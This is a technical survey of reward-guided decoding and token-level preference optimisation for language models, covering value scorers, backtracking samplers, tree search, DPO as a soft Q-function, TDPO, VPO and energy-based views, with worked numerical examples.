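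The scorer can also rank finished answers. When Zhou and colleagues sampled eight unsteered answers from Llama 3 8B and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.9%, compared with 78.4% from steering a single answer. A majority vote without any scorer did about as well, at 85.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the majority vote reached 57.0%, the best-scored answer 54.0% and a single steered answer 46.7%. Majority voting is therefore a strong baseline when a problem has one short final answer and there is enough computation to sample eight answers. Steering all eight answers and weighting their votes by the scorer's ratings raised accuracy further, to 89.2% on GSM8K and 60.6% on MATH.

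Zhou and colleagues also changed one part of the training at a time and measured accuracy on held-out training problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, Q♯ scored 67.4% after one round and 68.5% after a second. The one-round score fell to 64.5% when training used only one prefix per response, and to 65.4% when squared error replaced the classification loss. Both losses have the same ideal prediction, but squared error barely distinguishes between very low success rates, and differences between those rates greatly affect the soft value. This may explain part of the drop with squared error.

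### How scorer errors accumulate

Suppose a scorer's value V̂ is within ε of V_soft at every prefix, and let g = (V̂ − V_soft)/β be the error in units of β. The steered policy π̂ differs from the optimal policy π* by

log π̂(a | s) − log π*(a | s) = g(sa) − log Σ_b π*(b | s) exp(g(sb)).

Both terms on the right lie between −ε/β and ε/β, so each token's log-probability is wrong by at most 2ε/β. Over T tokens, the response's log-probability is therefore wrong by at most 2εT/β.

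With ε = 0.01, β = 0.25 and T = 100, the bound is 8, so a response could be about 3,000 times more or less likely than it should be, even though the scorer is very accurate. At prefix B, an error of 0.01 corresponds to predicting a 52% chance of success when the true chance is 50%.

This is a worst case. All the errors along the response must have the same sign, and at every step nearly all the probability must be on tokens whose errors have the opposite sign. If each token's log-probability were instead off by 0.04 in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel. The typical total error after 100 tokens would be 0.4, which changes the response's probability by a factor of 1.5.

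A large error in one response's probability may also have little effect on the objective. The loss relative to the optimum is β times the KL divergence from π̂ to π*. Hoeffding's lemma limits this divergence to ε²/(2β²) per token, so the loss is at most Tε²/(2β). In the example, that is 0.02 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. But the bound grows with the square of ε, and at ε = 0.1 it is 2, which is too large to guarantee anything. The critics that Chen and colleagues measured had average errors of around 0.15.

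Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct two cases where small or harmless-looking errors ruin tokenwise decoding. In the first, the reference model picks *a*, *b* or *c* at random, and only responses without *c* are acceptable. The scorer slightly overrates every prefix that ends in *a*. The paper measures errors as a ratio of exp(V_soft/β), so an error of 0.01 in V_soft at β = 0.25 is a factor of 1.041. The decoder then picks *a* 51% of the time instead of 50%. In 100 tokens, this adds one *a* on average, well within the normal variation of about five. In 10,000 tokens, it adds 100, twice the normal variation, so the outputs are recognizably different from correct samples. Every response still avoids *c*, so the reward doesn't fall.

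The second case does affect the reward. The reference model writes random zeros and ones, and the reward is the fraction of ones. The scorer's values are correct but arrive one token late. Since the value after a new token doesn't yet depend on that token, 0 and 1 get the same rating and the scorer has no effect. The expected reward stays at 0.5, while the optimal policy in this example gets 0.73. One step later the scorer's value reflects the bad choice, but a decoder that only adds tokens can't undo it.

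### Sampling that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), allows the decoder to delete tokens. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. Let ẑ(s) be the scorer's estimate of exp(V_soft(s)/β). From prefix s, the possible moves have these weights:

- adding token a: π_ref(a | s) ẑ(sa)
- deleting the last token: ẑ(s)

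At each step, the program stays where it is with probability one half, which simplifies the mathematics. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the current text if it is a complete response and starts again if not. For complete responses, it uses the true reward instead of the scorer's estimate whenever it can.

If the scorer is exact, the weights for adding tokens sum to z(s), so the walk is equally likely to go forwards or back. If the continuations turn out worse than the scorer predicted for s, going back becomes more likely.

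Suppose the scorer on the two-step tree wrongly assigns B a value of 0.6, the same as A. A tokenwise decoder then picks each half the time, although the optimal policy picks B with probability 0.716. At B, VGB has a weight of 11.02 for deleting B, 27.30 for the good ending and 0.50 for the bad one. When it moves from B, it therefore deletes B 28% of the time, compared with 50% for deleting A when it moves from A. In the long run, the completed responses have probabilities of 0.284 for A, 0.703 for the good B response and 0.013 for the bad one, exactly as under the optimal policy.

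The error at B doesn't affect these proportions because the walk, once settled, crosses every branch equally often in both directions. The time it spends at a complete response is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(R/β), which doesn't involve the values of intermediate prefixes. Inaccurate intermediate values make the walk slower to settle. Sinclair and Jerrum introduced the original version of this walk in 1989 to sample solutions of logical problems, using rough counts of the solutions each partial assignment allows.

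### What backtracking guarantees

Let H be the length of the response, and suppose every intermediate estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the truth. If the final rewards are exact, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the number of steps VGB needs grows roughly as

H² (1 + ε_V)⁴.

Its completed responses can then follow the optimal distribution as closely as the user wants. Scorer errors lengthen the computation, but they no longer compound as the response gets longer. At β = 0.25, an error of 0.01 adds about 17% to the bound, and an error of 0.1 multiplies it by five.

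For 100 tokens, H² is 10,000, and each step must compare all possible next tokens. The walk may also stop at an incomplete response and have to restart, which raises the total to about H³. Making the walk spend more time at complete responses reduces the total to about H². Rejection sampling over whole responses is also exact, but the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length.

A second theorem drops the requirement for exact final rewards and assumes only that the scorer is accurate on average over responses from the optimal policy. The step count then grows as H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. For all but a fraction δ of the optimal policy's responses, the probability VGB gives a response is too low by a factor of at most 48H(1 + ε_V)²/δ. With H = 100, δ = 0.1 and an error factor of 1.041, this bound is about 52,000, which is worse than the tokenwise bound of 3,000 above. At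 1,000 tokens, it is about 520,000, while the tokenwise bound is e⁸⁰, or about 10³⁵.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure even this average accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that neither a small mean squared error in the soft value nor accuracy on the reference model's responses is enough for any efficient sampler. A scorer can have low error on its training data but be wrong about the rare prefixes that the optimal policy favours.

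### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small problems with trained scorers. In the problem with a, b and c, its outputs were closer to the correct distribution than a tokenwise decoder's, and the advantage grew with length. In another problem, where the scorer was reliable only at certain positions, VGB found correct responses faster.

They also trained a language model to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones, and had it complete a prefix of 16 round brackets. They compared VGB with blockwise decoding at many block sizes and numbers of candidates. No blockwise setting was both more accurate and more varied than VGB.

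In a more realistic experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's average error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for tokenwise decoding, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods were about the same in the types of object in their test cases and the number of distinct test cases.

The experiments stopped the walk as soon as it reached a complete response. This shortcut saves time, but the theorem doesn't cover it and it can bias the result. On the two-step tree with the wrong value at B, stopping early gives B a probability of 0.589, which is better than the tokenwise decoder's 0.5 but well short of 0.716. Even with the shortcut, VGB's improvements usually required more computation, and the experiments didn't show that it helps a large model reason over thousands of tokens.

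### Tree search guided by a weaker model

According to Rohatgi and colleagues, a scorer's errors don't compound if its values are exact for some other reward. Tokenwise decoding then samples correctly for that reward, and the only error is the difference between it and the intended reward. The log-ratio of a tuned language model's probabilities to those of its untuned version has this property when used to steer the untuned version.

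Ding and colleagues' W2S-AlignTree uses the same kind of log-ratio, but computes it from two small models to guide a larger one. The property no longer holds exactly, because the larger model assigns different probabilities to continuations than the small models do.

W2S-AlignTree builds a tree of partial responses with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use. It repeatedly walks down the tree and at each branch picks the child s with the highest value of

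R(s) + c · P(s) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(s)) · (1 + w · H(s)).

Here R(s) is the best log-ratio found so far in that part of the tree, and P(s) is the large model's average probability for the new tokens. N counts visits, H(s) is the large model's uncertainty about what comes next, and c and w are constants. The second term directs the search towards options that are plausible under the large model but have rarely been tried.

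At the end of the path, the large model proposes several short continuations and the small models score them. Each parent then takes the highest score among its children. When the search ends, the program ranks the complete responses it found and returns the best. (The printed formula for this ranking divides one log-probability by the other. Taken literally, that would favour the responses the tuned model likes least, so it is presumably a misprint for the log of the ratio.)

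This search looks for one high-scoring response, whereas VGB is meant to sample from the KL optimum. A parent's value doesn't depend on how rare its best continuation is, which is also true of Rashid and colleagues' best-completion scores. The large model's probabilities affect only which options the search explores, so the results depend more heavily on the scorer.

Taking the maximum worked well in practice, though. A separate reward model gave Llama3-8B's summaries a score of 2.18 with the maximum and 1.46 with the average of the children's scores. Removing the uncertainty term lowered the score only to 2.12. The small models in this test were 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, and they also raised Llama 2 7B Chat's summary score from 2.14 to 2.78.

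For general instructions, Ding and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version to guide eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the results with two reward models, giving 16 comparisons. W2S-AlignTree scored highest in 12. A simpler beam search with the same guidance scored highest in the other four, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Unguided | Beam search | W2S-AlignTree |
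|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.68 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.97 |

These scores come from the reward model trained on the same kind of data as the test. The tuned 1B model scores 0.64 by itself, and it improved Qwen2.5-7B even though Qwen2.5-7B already scored higher. But guided Llama3-8B still scored far below its 1B guide, so a user would have got better answers, at least by this measure, from the small model alone.

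### One correction for every prefix

Cohen and colleagues instead replace the prefix scorer with their fixed list of logit corrections. The method suits users who can access a model only through a service that returns token probabilities and lets them adjust logits.

To find the corrections, they sample responses from the unmodified model, pick random positions in them, and calculate for each token a

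ẑ(a) = average of 1{y_t = a} exp(R/β) / π_ref(a | s_t).

The indicator 1{y_t = a} is 1 when the sampled token is a and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the token's probability prevents common tokens from getting high values just because they appear often. At the first step of the tree, B appears half the time, so the division doubles its contribution and gives the correct average of 27.80. The correction requires no gradients. It is the logarithm of ẑ(a) plus a small constant, which limits the effect of tokens with little data.

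For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's guaranteed gain is at most 0.25. Cohen and colleagues prove that using one list of corrections everywhere lowers this guarantee by ε√(T/8), where ε measures how far the fixed corrections are from the ideal ones across the whole vocabulary. At T = 2,048, the reduction is 16ε, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.016. This condition is very strict for a list of over 100,000 numbers, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

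With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on 5,000 MATH problems rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that test had only 45 questions, so this is 13 correct answers instead of 10.

The gains may come more from better presentation than from better reasoning. The learned corrections favour mathematical formatting, digits and a string that marks the end of the answer, and they discourage restating the question or drifting into a tutorial. The grading program also marks an answer wrong if it can't extract it from the text. The unmodified model scored only 33.9% on GSM8K in this set-up, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 82.9% for the same model with a different prompt. A model that often loses marks for the form of its answers can gain a lot from a fixed correction.

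Cohen and colleagues also used the method to shorten responses while preserving accuracy on validation problems. Average length on MATH fell from 941 to 864 tokens for Llama and from 316 to 299 for Gemma 2 9B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-4B. Training about ten million added weights with GRPO shortened responses much more, to 466 tokens for Llama and 5.5 for Gemma. The GRPO reward for a correct answer was inversely proportional to its length, so one correct answer of 5.5 tokens received as much reward as 57 correct answers of Gemma's original length. This reward strongly favors skipping the reasoning, even if many more answers are wrong as a result.

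## Direct preference optimisation as a soft Q-function

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a prefix scorer. Its original derivation treats each response as a single action. One can also derive DPO from the token-level MDP, in which case the trained model's token probabilities encode soft values.

### The one-action derivation

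DPO learns from the same pairs of responses as a reward model. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the basis of the reward-model loss, assumes that annotators' choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ), with σ as in that loss.

On the two-step tree, annotators who follow this model prefer the good B response to the bad B response 73% of the time, the good B response to A 60% of the time, and A to the bad B response 65% of the time.

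The older approach fits a reward model to these choices and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO merges the two stages, in a derivation that Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, set out clearly:

1. For any reward R, the best policy under the KL penalty is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)/Z(x).
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).
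3. In the Bradley–Terry formula, β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels.
4. Replacing π* with the model in training, π_θ, and maximising the likelihood of the annotators' choices gives the DPO loss.

For a pair in which annotators preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

The cancellation in the third step is what makes DPO practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward. (Two of the one-action formulas printed in Rafailov and colleagues' paper contain slips. The exponent in the first lacks the division by β, and the second ends in −Z(x) instead of +β log Z(x).)

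The coefficient β determines how much a given preference changes the policy's probabilities. A 73% preference for the good B response over the bad one implies a reward gap of 1. The loss is lowest when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by this gap divided by β, which is 4 at β = 0.25.

This depends on annotators sometimes disagreeing. If they always preferred the good ending, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimise it. The model would then move ever further from the reference, whatever the value of β. Mei and colleagues mention an alternative, identity preference optimisation, whose developers object to using the Bradley–Terry model to turn pairwise choices into numerical rewards.

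### The token-level derivation

For single tokens, the log-ratio gives the reward less directly, because the optimal probability of a token also depends on everything that could follow it. The derivation therefore has to separate the token's own reward from the value of the next prefix. Rafailov and colleagues do this with the soft Bellman equation. They assume that annotators compare the sums of the token rewards in the two responses.

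They fold β log π_ref into the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(sa),

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β), with V = 0 once the response has ended.

V is still V_soft, but the Q-values are different. At the prompt of the tree, Q is now 0.427 for A and 0.658 for B, instead of 0.6 and 0.831 under the earlier convention. Under the new convention, the optimal policy is π*(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). This is a softmax, the operation that turns a language model's logits into probabilities.

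The derivation first inverts the Bellman equation to get the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V(sa).

The formula for the policy gives Q(s, a) = β log π*(a | s) + V(s). Substituting this in,

r(s, a) = β log( π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s) − V(sa).

Now add up the rewards along a response that passes through the prefixes s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The values contribute V(s₀) − V(s₁) + V(s₁) − V(s₂) and so on, and every intermediate value cancels. Since V(s_T) = 0,

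Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = β Σ_t log( π*(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) + V(s₀).

Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V(s₀) cancels in the difference between their total rewards. This term equals β log Z(x), which cancelled in the one-action derivation. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the loss is the same as in that derivation. Existing DPO models therefore need no retraining, but each token's log-ratio can now be interpreted on its own.

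The intermediate values cancel because appending a token leads to exactly one prefix, so the value subtracted at one step is the value added at the next. If a tool or a user influenced the next state, the Bellman equation would contain the average value of the possible next states, which would generally differ from the value of the state that actually occurred.

On the tree, the optimal policy for β = 0.25 has these implicit rewards:

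| Token | Optimal probability | Reference probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.284 | 0.5 | −0.141 |
| B | 0.716 | 0.5 | +0.090 |
| Good ending after B | 0.982 | 0.5 | +0.169 |
| Bad ending after B | 0.018 | 0.5 | −0.831 |

Endings after A get zero because the optimal policy leaves their probabilities unchanged. The total is 0.259 for the good B response, −0.741 for the bad one and −0.141 for A. Each total is the response's reward minus 0.741, the soft value of the prompt.

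Training doesn't assign these amounts to tokens explicitly. For any one pair, the gradient of the loss gives the same weight to the log-probability of every token in the preferred response, and the opposite weight to that of every token in the other response. This resembles GRPO's equal split of credit. Tokens end up with different log-ratios because different pairs affect different tokens. For example, when both responses start with B, the two weights on B cancel and the pair affects only the second token.

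### The one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions

The Bellman equation can be used to compute Q-values from rewards or rewards from Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in the token-level MDP, every reward function has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and every possible Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function.

The proof that two different reward functions can't share a Q-function works backwards from the ends of the responses to a token where the rewards differ but all later rewards agree. The value of the next prefix depends only on later rewards, so it is the same under both functions, and the Q-values at that token must therefore differ. This argument needs the tree structure, because "later" has a clear meaning only if the process can never return to an earlier state.

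Loops can break the one-to-one match between reward functions and Q-functions. Suppose a process has one state and one action, which leads back to that state with zero reward. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is Q = 0 + Q, which any number satisfies. With a discount factor γ < 1, it becomes Q = γQ, whose only solution is zero. Earlier work on the match relied on discounting for this reason, but text generation doesn't need it because it never returns to an earlier state.

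The other half of the proof starts with arbitrary Q-values, calculates V at every prefix, and sets the reward of each token to Q(s, a) − V(sa). (The proof leaves out β log π_ref, but this doesn't matter because π_ref is fixed and one can subtract the term too.) The proof uses deterministic transitions here, since each token leads to a single V. With random transitions, one would need to know the probabilities of the possible next states to subtract their average V. In text generation, a program can calculate a token's reward from the logits before and after it.

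Any language model's logits are therefore optimal soft Q-values for some reward, however the model was trained. If the sampling temperature is β, the logits can serve directly as Q. Even a network with random weights is optimal for the reward that this calculation gives. The reference model is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere.

The result guarantees that a matching reward exists, but that reward may be undesirable. For example, a model that chooses the bad ending after B 99% of the time has an implicit reward of +0.171 for the bad ending and −0.978 for the good one, so the model is optimal for a reward that favours bad endings. Whether DPO learns a good reward depends on the comparisons and on how well the model generalises from them.

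### What preferences can identify

As Mei and colleagues point out, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so even perfect preference data can't recover the original reward completely. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between the rewards unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same.

Rewards for individual tokens are much less certain. Annotators compare whole responses, and many sets of token rewards give the same totals. The standard way to describe this freedom is potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace the reward with

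r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(sa) − Φ(s).

Over a complete response, the added terms cancel except for Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero at the end of every response, the total rewards of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, −Φ(prompt), so their ranking, the preference probabilities and the KL-optimal policy stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues credit the general result on optimal policies to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues and extend it to preference probabilities in the token-level MDP.

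The shaping function can be arbitrary at every unfinished prefix. In reinforcement learning, designers use it to give an agent earlier feedback without changing which behaviour is best. Here the same freedom means that preferences can't reveal when the reward arrived. These three token-level rewards for the tree all give the same preference probabilities:

| Reward | A | Ending after A | B | Good ending | Bad ending |
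|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, paid at the end | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped with V_ref | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaped with V_soft | −0.141 | 0 | +0.090 | +0.169 | −0.831 |

For the first token, A has the higher immediate reward in the second row and B has the higher one in the third, yet both rewards have the same optimal policy, which picks B with probability 0.716. In the second row, B's lower immediate reward is followed by an expected gain from the second token under the optimal policy.

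The third row is DPO's implicit reward. Shaping with V_soft moves all expected future gains into the current token's reward, so the soft value of every remaining prefix is zero. The policy can then weight each token by π_ref(a | s) exp(r′(s, a)/β), without a term for future value. No other shaped version of the original reward has this property.

On a tree, two token rewards that give every response to a prompt the same total differ only by shaping. Let Φ(s) be the difference between the two sums of rewards along the path to s. Exactly one path leads to each prefix, so Φ is well defined, and the two rewards for adding token a to s differ by Φ(sa) − Φ(s). If two paths could lead to the same state, they might give different values of Φ there.

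Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any per-token reward, provided each comparison is between complete responses to the same prompt. This holds with enough data, a sufficiently flexible model and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. But DPO doesn't necessarily recover the reward itself. If a teacher gave one mark for the method and another for the answer, DPO would learn the right policy from comparisons of total marks, but the log-ratios wouldn't show how the teacher had divided them. A token can have a negative log-ratio because it makes a good ending less likely, even if nobody objects to the token itself.

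The comparisons in the data must also connect the responses. If every pair compares the good B response with the bad one, DPO can learn how to finish B, but it needs comparisons with A to learn how often to choose B. In a real dataset, each prompt usually has only a few responses, so the model has to generalise from other prompts for nearly all of the tree.

Rafailov and colleagues call the log-ratio an optimal advantage function. This is correct if the Q-value leaves out β log π_ref, because β times the log-ratio then equals Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). With their own Q, however, Q − V equals β log π*, which for B is −0.083 instead of +0.090. Under the optimal policy, the average soft advantage at each prefix is β times the KL divergence from the reference, or 0.024 at the prompt of the tree, whereas ordinary advantages average to zero.

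### Adding token-level KL terms

DPO's loss is the same in both derivations, but other token-level objectives lead to different losses. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted closer control over how far the model moves from the reference at each token. When they trained a model with DPO on film reviews, its divergence from the reference grew much faster along the rejected responses than along the preferred ones.

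At each prefix, their method, TDPO, maximises the token's expected advantage under the reference model minus β times the KL divergence. This is the objective of controlled decoding with λ = 1/β, so it has the same solution. Rearranged, that solution is

Q_ref(s, a) = β log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + β log Z(s),

where Q_ref is the expected reward if the reference model writes everything after token a, and Z(s) is the normaliser.

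With Q_ref, the normalisers Z(s) don't cancel along the response as they do in DPO. With soft values, the previous token's Q-value includes β log Z(s), so the two terms cancel, but Q_ref includes the reference value of s instead. At B on the tree, β log Z is 0.831, while the Q_ref value for choosing B includes 0.5.

Zeng and colleagues solve this by writing the preference model in terms of advantages. The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt, so the difference between two sums is the difference between the two rewards. Each advantage is Q_ref for the chosen token minus the average of Q_ref over the reference model's tokens. Both contain the same β log Z(s), which cancels and leaves

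A_ref(s, a) = β log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + β KL( π_ref(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ).

In this KL term, the average is over the reference model's tokens. It is the opposite direction from the usual penalty, and it becomes large when the new model nearly stops using a token that the reference model often chooses. Summing over a response and substituting into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first version of the TDPO loss:

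−log σ( u + β D(y_w) − β D(y_l) ).

Here u is DPO's difference between implicit rewards, and D(y) is the sum of the new KL terms over all prefixes of response y. Minimising this loss discourages divergence along the rejected response but encourages it along the preferred one, because a larger D(y_w) lowers the loss. Zeng and colleagues then modify this version.

Changing the loss also changes the best policy. Given perfect preference data from the tree, DPO learns to choose B with probability 0.716, while the first version of TDPO learns to choose it with probability 0.401. Both fit the preferences exactly. For B, TDPO's log-ratio contributes −0.055 and the KL term +0.005, which add up to the reference advantage of −0.05.

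TDPO's policy is the same as controlled decoding's, so it falls short of the maximum value of reward minus KL penalty by the same amount, whereas DPO reaches that maximum. Zeng and colleagues prove that a policy improves on the reference if its average reference advantage is non-negative at every prefix. TDPO's solution meets this condition, but that doesn't guarantee that it is optimal. TDPO's loss might still work better than DPO's in practice, where data is limited and models don't fit it perfectly. Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO balances alignment and diversity better than DPO on sentiment and dialogue tasks.

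### Using the value to control exploration

The constant that preferences leave undetermined doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it matters when an algorithm uses the value itself. Mei and colleagues developed value-incentivized preference optimisation (VPO) to handle uncertainty about the reward. When training can collect new comparisons, VPO favours reward functions with a high optimal value, which encourages the model to try responses that might be good. With a fixed dataset, it favours reward functions with a low optimal value, which discourages the model from relying on high rewards with little evidence behind them.

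Raising every reward for a prompt by 10 would raise this value by 10 without affecting the fit to the preferences. VPO therefore fixes the constant by requiring the average reward to be zero under a chosen calibration policy, π_cal.

The token-level derivation gives the value almost immediately. For every response, V_soft(x) is the total reward minus the total implicit reward. Averaging both over π_cal removes the reward term and leaves

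E[V_soft(x)] = −β E[ Σ_t log( π(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) ], where π_cal writes the tokens.

If the reference model is π_cal on the tree, calibration subtracts 0.55 from every reward. The optimal value falls from 0.741 to 0.191, which matches the formula.

Token-level VPO adds a multiple of this average log-ratio to the DPO loss. The sign of the added term is set so that it pushes the model away from responses typical of π_cal when training uses new comparisons, and towards them when the dataset is fixed. If the preferred answers in the dataset serve as π_cal, the term is much like one that other researchers added to stop DPO from making preferred answers less likely.

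The token log-ratios again sum to the response's log-ratio, so the token-level and response-level versions of VPO have the same loss. This is the main difference from TDPO, whose extra terms depend on the probabilities of tokens that neither response used.

Mei and colleagues prove that VPO's average shortfall from the optimum shrinks as it collects comparisons, if the reward is a linear function of known features. The bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's parameters. With C = 1, the factor is about 400 at β = 0.25 and 3.6 billion at β = 0.05, so the bound is of little use for estimating how much data a weakly penalised model needs.

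### Autoregressive and energy-based models

The match between rewards and Q-functions also appears outside reinforcement learning. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score S(x, y), the negative of its energy, and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(S(x, y)). An autoregressive model instead scores individual next tokens. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same distributions.

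The KL-optimal policy is an energy-based model with score S = R/β + log π_ref. On the tree, the scores are 1.71 for A, 2.61 for the good B response and −1.39 for the bad B response. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total gives the same probabilities as before, 0.284, 0.703 and 0.013.

To turn these into token probabilities, one adds up the probabilities of all responses that pass through each prefix and divides each total by its parent's total. B gets 0.703 + 0.013 = 0.716, and the good ending after B gets 0.703/0.716 = 0.982. This is the chain rule of probability and involves no reinforcement learning. Writing the same calculation in terms of scores gives

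q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(q(s, a)),

with only r(s, a) at the last token. Here r divides the response's score among its tokens, for example by putting all of it on the last one. This is the soft Bellman recursion with β = 1 and the reference model absorbed into the reward. Blondel and colleagues therefore arrive at essentially the same match as Rafailov and colleagues, starting from probability theory.

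Computing rewards from token scores takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the response length. The reverse requires exact planning, so the number of operations grows exponentially with the response length.

Ordinary language-model training avoids the compute-intensive calculation. It uses teacher forcing, which raises the probability of each token in the example texts given the true preceding text. Blondel and colleagues prove that the lowest loss teacher forcing can reach equals the lowest loss of an energy-based model trained on the same texts, if both models can represent any function. The scores of the best next-token predictor then incorporate the correct V, even though training never computes V explicitly.

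They checked this with models small enough to compute every sum exactly. The autoregressive network could read only the preceding tokens, while the energy-based one could read the whole sequence. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their losses were close throughout training. After conversion with the recursion, the energy-based model's scores also matched the autoregressive model's logits.

Blondel and colleagues argue that the minimum of the next-token training objective includes all the necessary lookahead, and that the difficulty lies in reaching it. Other researchers argue that next-token training is inherently short-sighted, which the star-graph task, in which a pretrained model guesses the first step of a path, seems to illustrate. Separating the objective from its optimisation is useful, but better optimisation may not be enough. An autoregressive network has to infer the value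 of all possible futures from the prefix alone, and Lin and colleagues' hardness results imply that for some distributions no network of reasonable size can do this.

Blondel and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the token scores. If every score is within ε of the correct one, the KL divergence between the two models over T tokens is at most 2Tε. For small errors, this bound is much looser than the earlier one from Hoeffding's lemma, which shrinks with the square of ε. They cite a theorem that a large enough transformer can make ε as small as desired, but its embedding vectors must grow with the vocabulary.

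*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) had already connected the two kinds of model. Adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and the paper's training method, E-ARM, uses this freedom to define an energy. In DPO, the same freedom corresponds to reward shaping. For example, adding 0.2 to both Q-values after B raises the reward of each ending by 0.2 and lowers the reward for choosing B by 0.2, so the total rewards stay the same.

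*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes autoregressive models as giving up the global energy to get conditional probabilities that are easy to sample from. Blondel and colleagues' conversion recovers a score for the whole response, but this score is just the response's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so it contains no information about quality beyond the model's probabilities.

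## Tests of the token-level reading

If DPO training were perfect, the implicit reward for each token would equal its soft advantage, Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). Real models learn from a limited number of comparisons between whole responses, so their implicit rewards may not match the soft advantages. Rafailov and colleagues looked for evidence of a match in three experiments with Pythia 2.8B, an open language model that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts.

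### Inserted errors

The first experiment inserted errors into correct summaries and coloured each token by its implicit reward. In one of the summarised posts, the writer had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and got an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The altered summary put the offer at $250,000 and called the job a management position. The tokens for both errors stood out with low rewards, and the rewards of the other tokens hardly changed. Two more examples, with a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" as the errors, gave the same result.

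The second error in the salary example, "management position", also receives a low reward. If annotators rejected any summary with a mistake, the wrong salary would already have ensured rejection, and the second error would have a soft advantage near zero. The low reward therefore suggests that the model learned a separate penalty for each error. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a promising sign that DPO can combine what it learns from different training examples, but they describe the evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

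Other examples are less favourable. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) colours a right and a wrong solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. The DPO model gave high rewards to line breaks in both solutions and failed to mark important amounts, including an incorrect "$135". *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) shows a response in which DPO gave high rewards to some of the good tokens but also to bad ones. Both papers propose competing methods and present selected examples, so this evidence is no stronger than the original colourings.

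The choice of checkpoint also affects which tokens have the largest implicit rewards. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward at several points in training. The ranking gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the final top 20%.

A quantitative test would compare the log-ratios with values measured by restarting generation. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measures token values this way, though it studies critic-free reinforcement learning, not DPO. It samples 256 continuations from a prefix and another 256 from the same prefix with the token added. Some continuations in the first group also start with that token, so the difference between the two average rewards understates how much better the token is than its alternatives. Dividing by 1 − π(a | s) corrects this. For A on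 the two-step tree, the difference is 0.05, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.1, the gap between 0.6 and 0.5.

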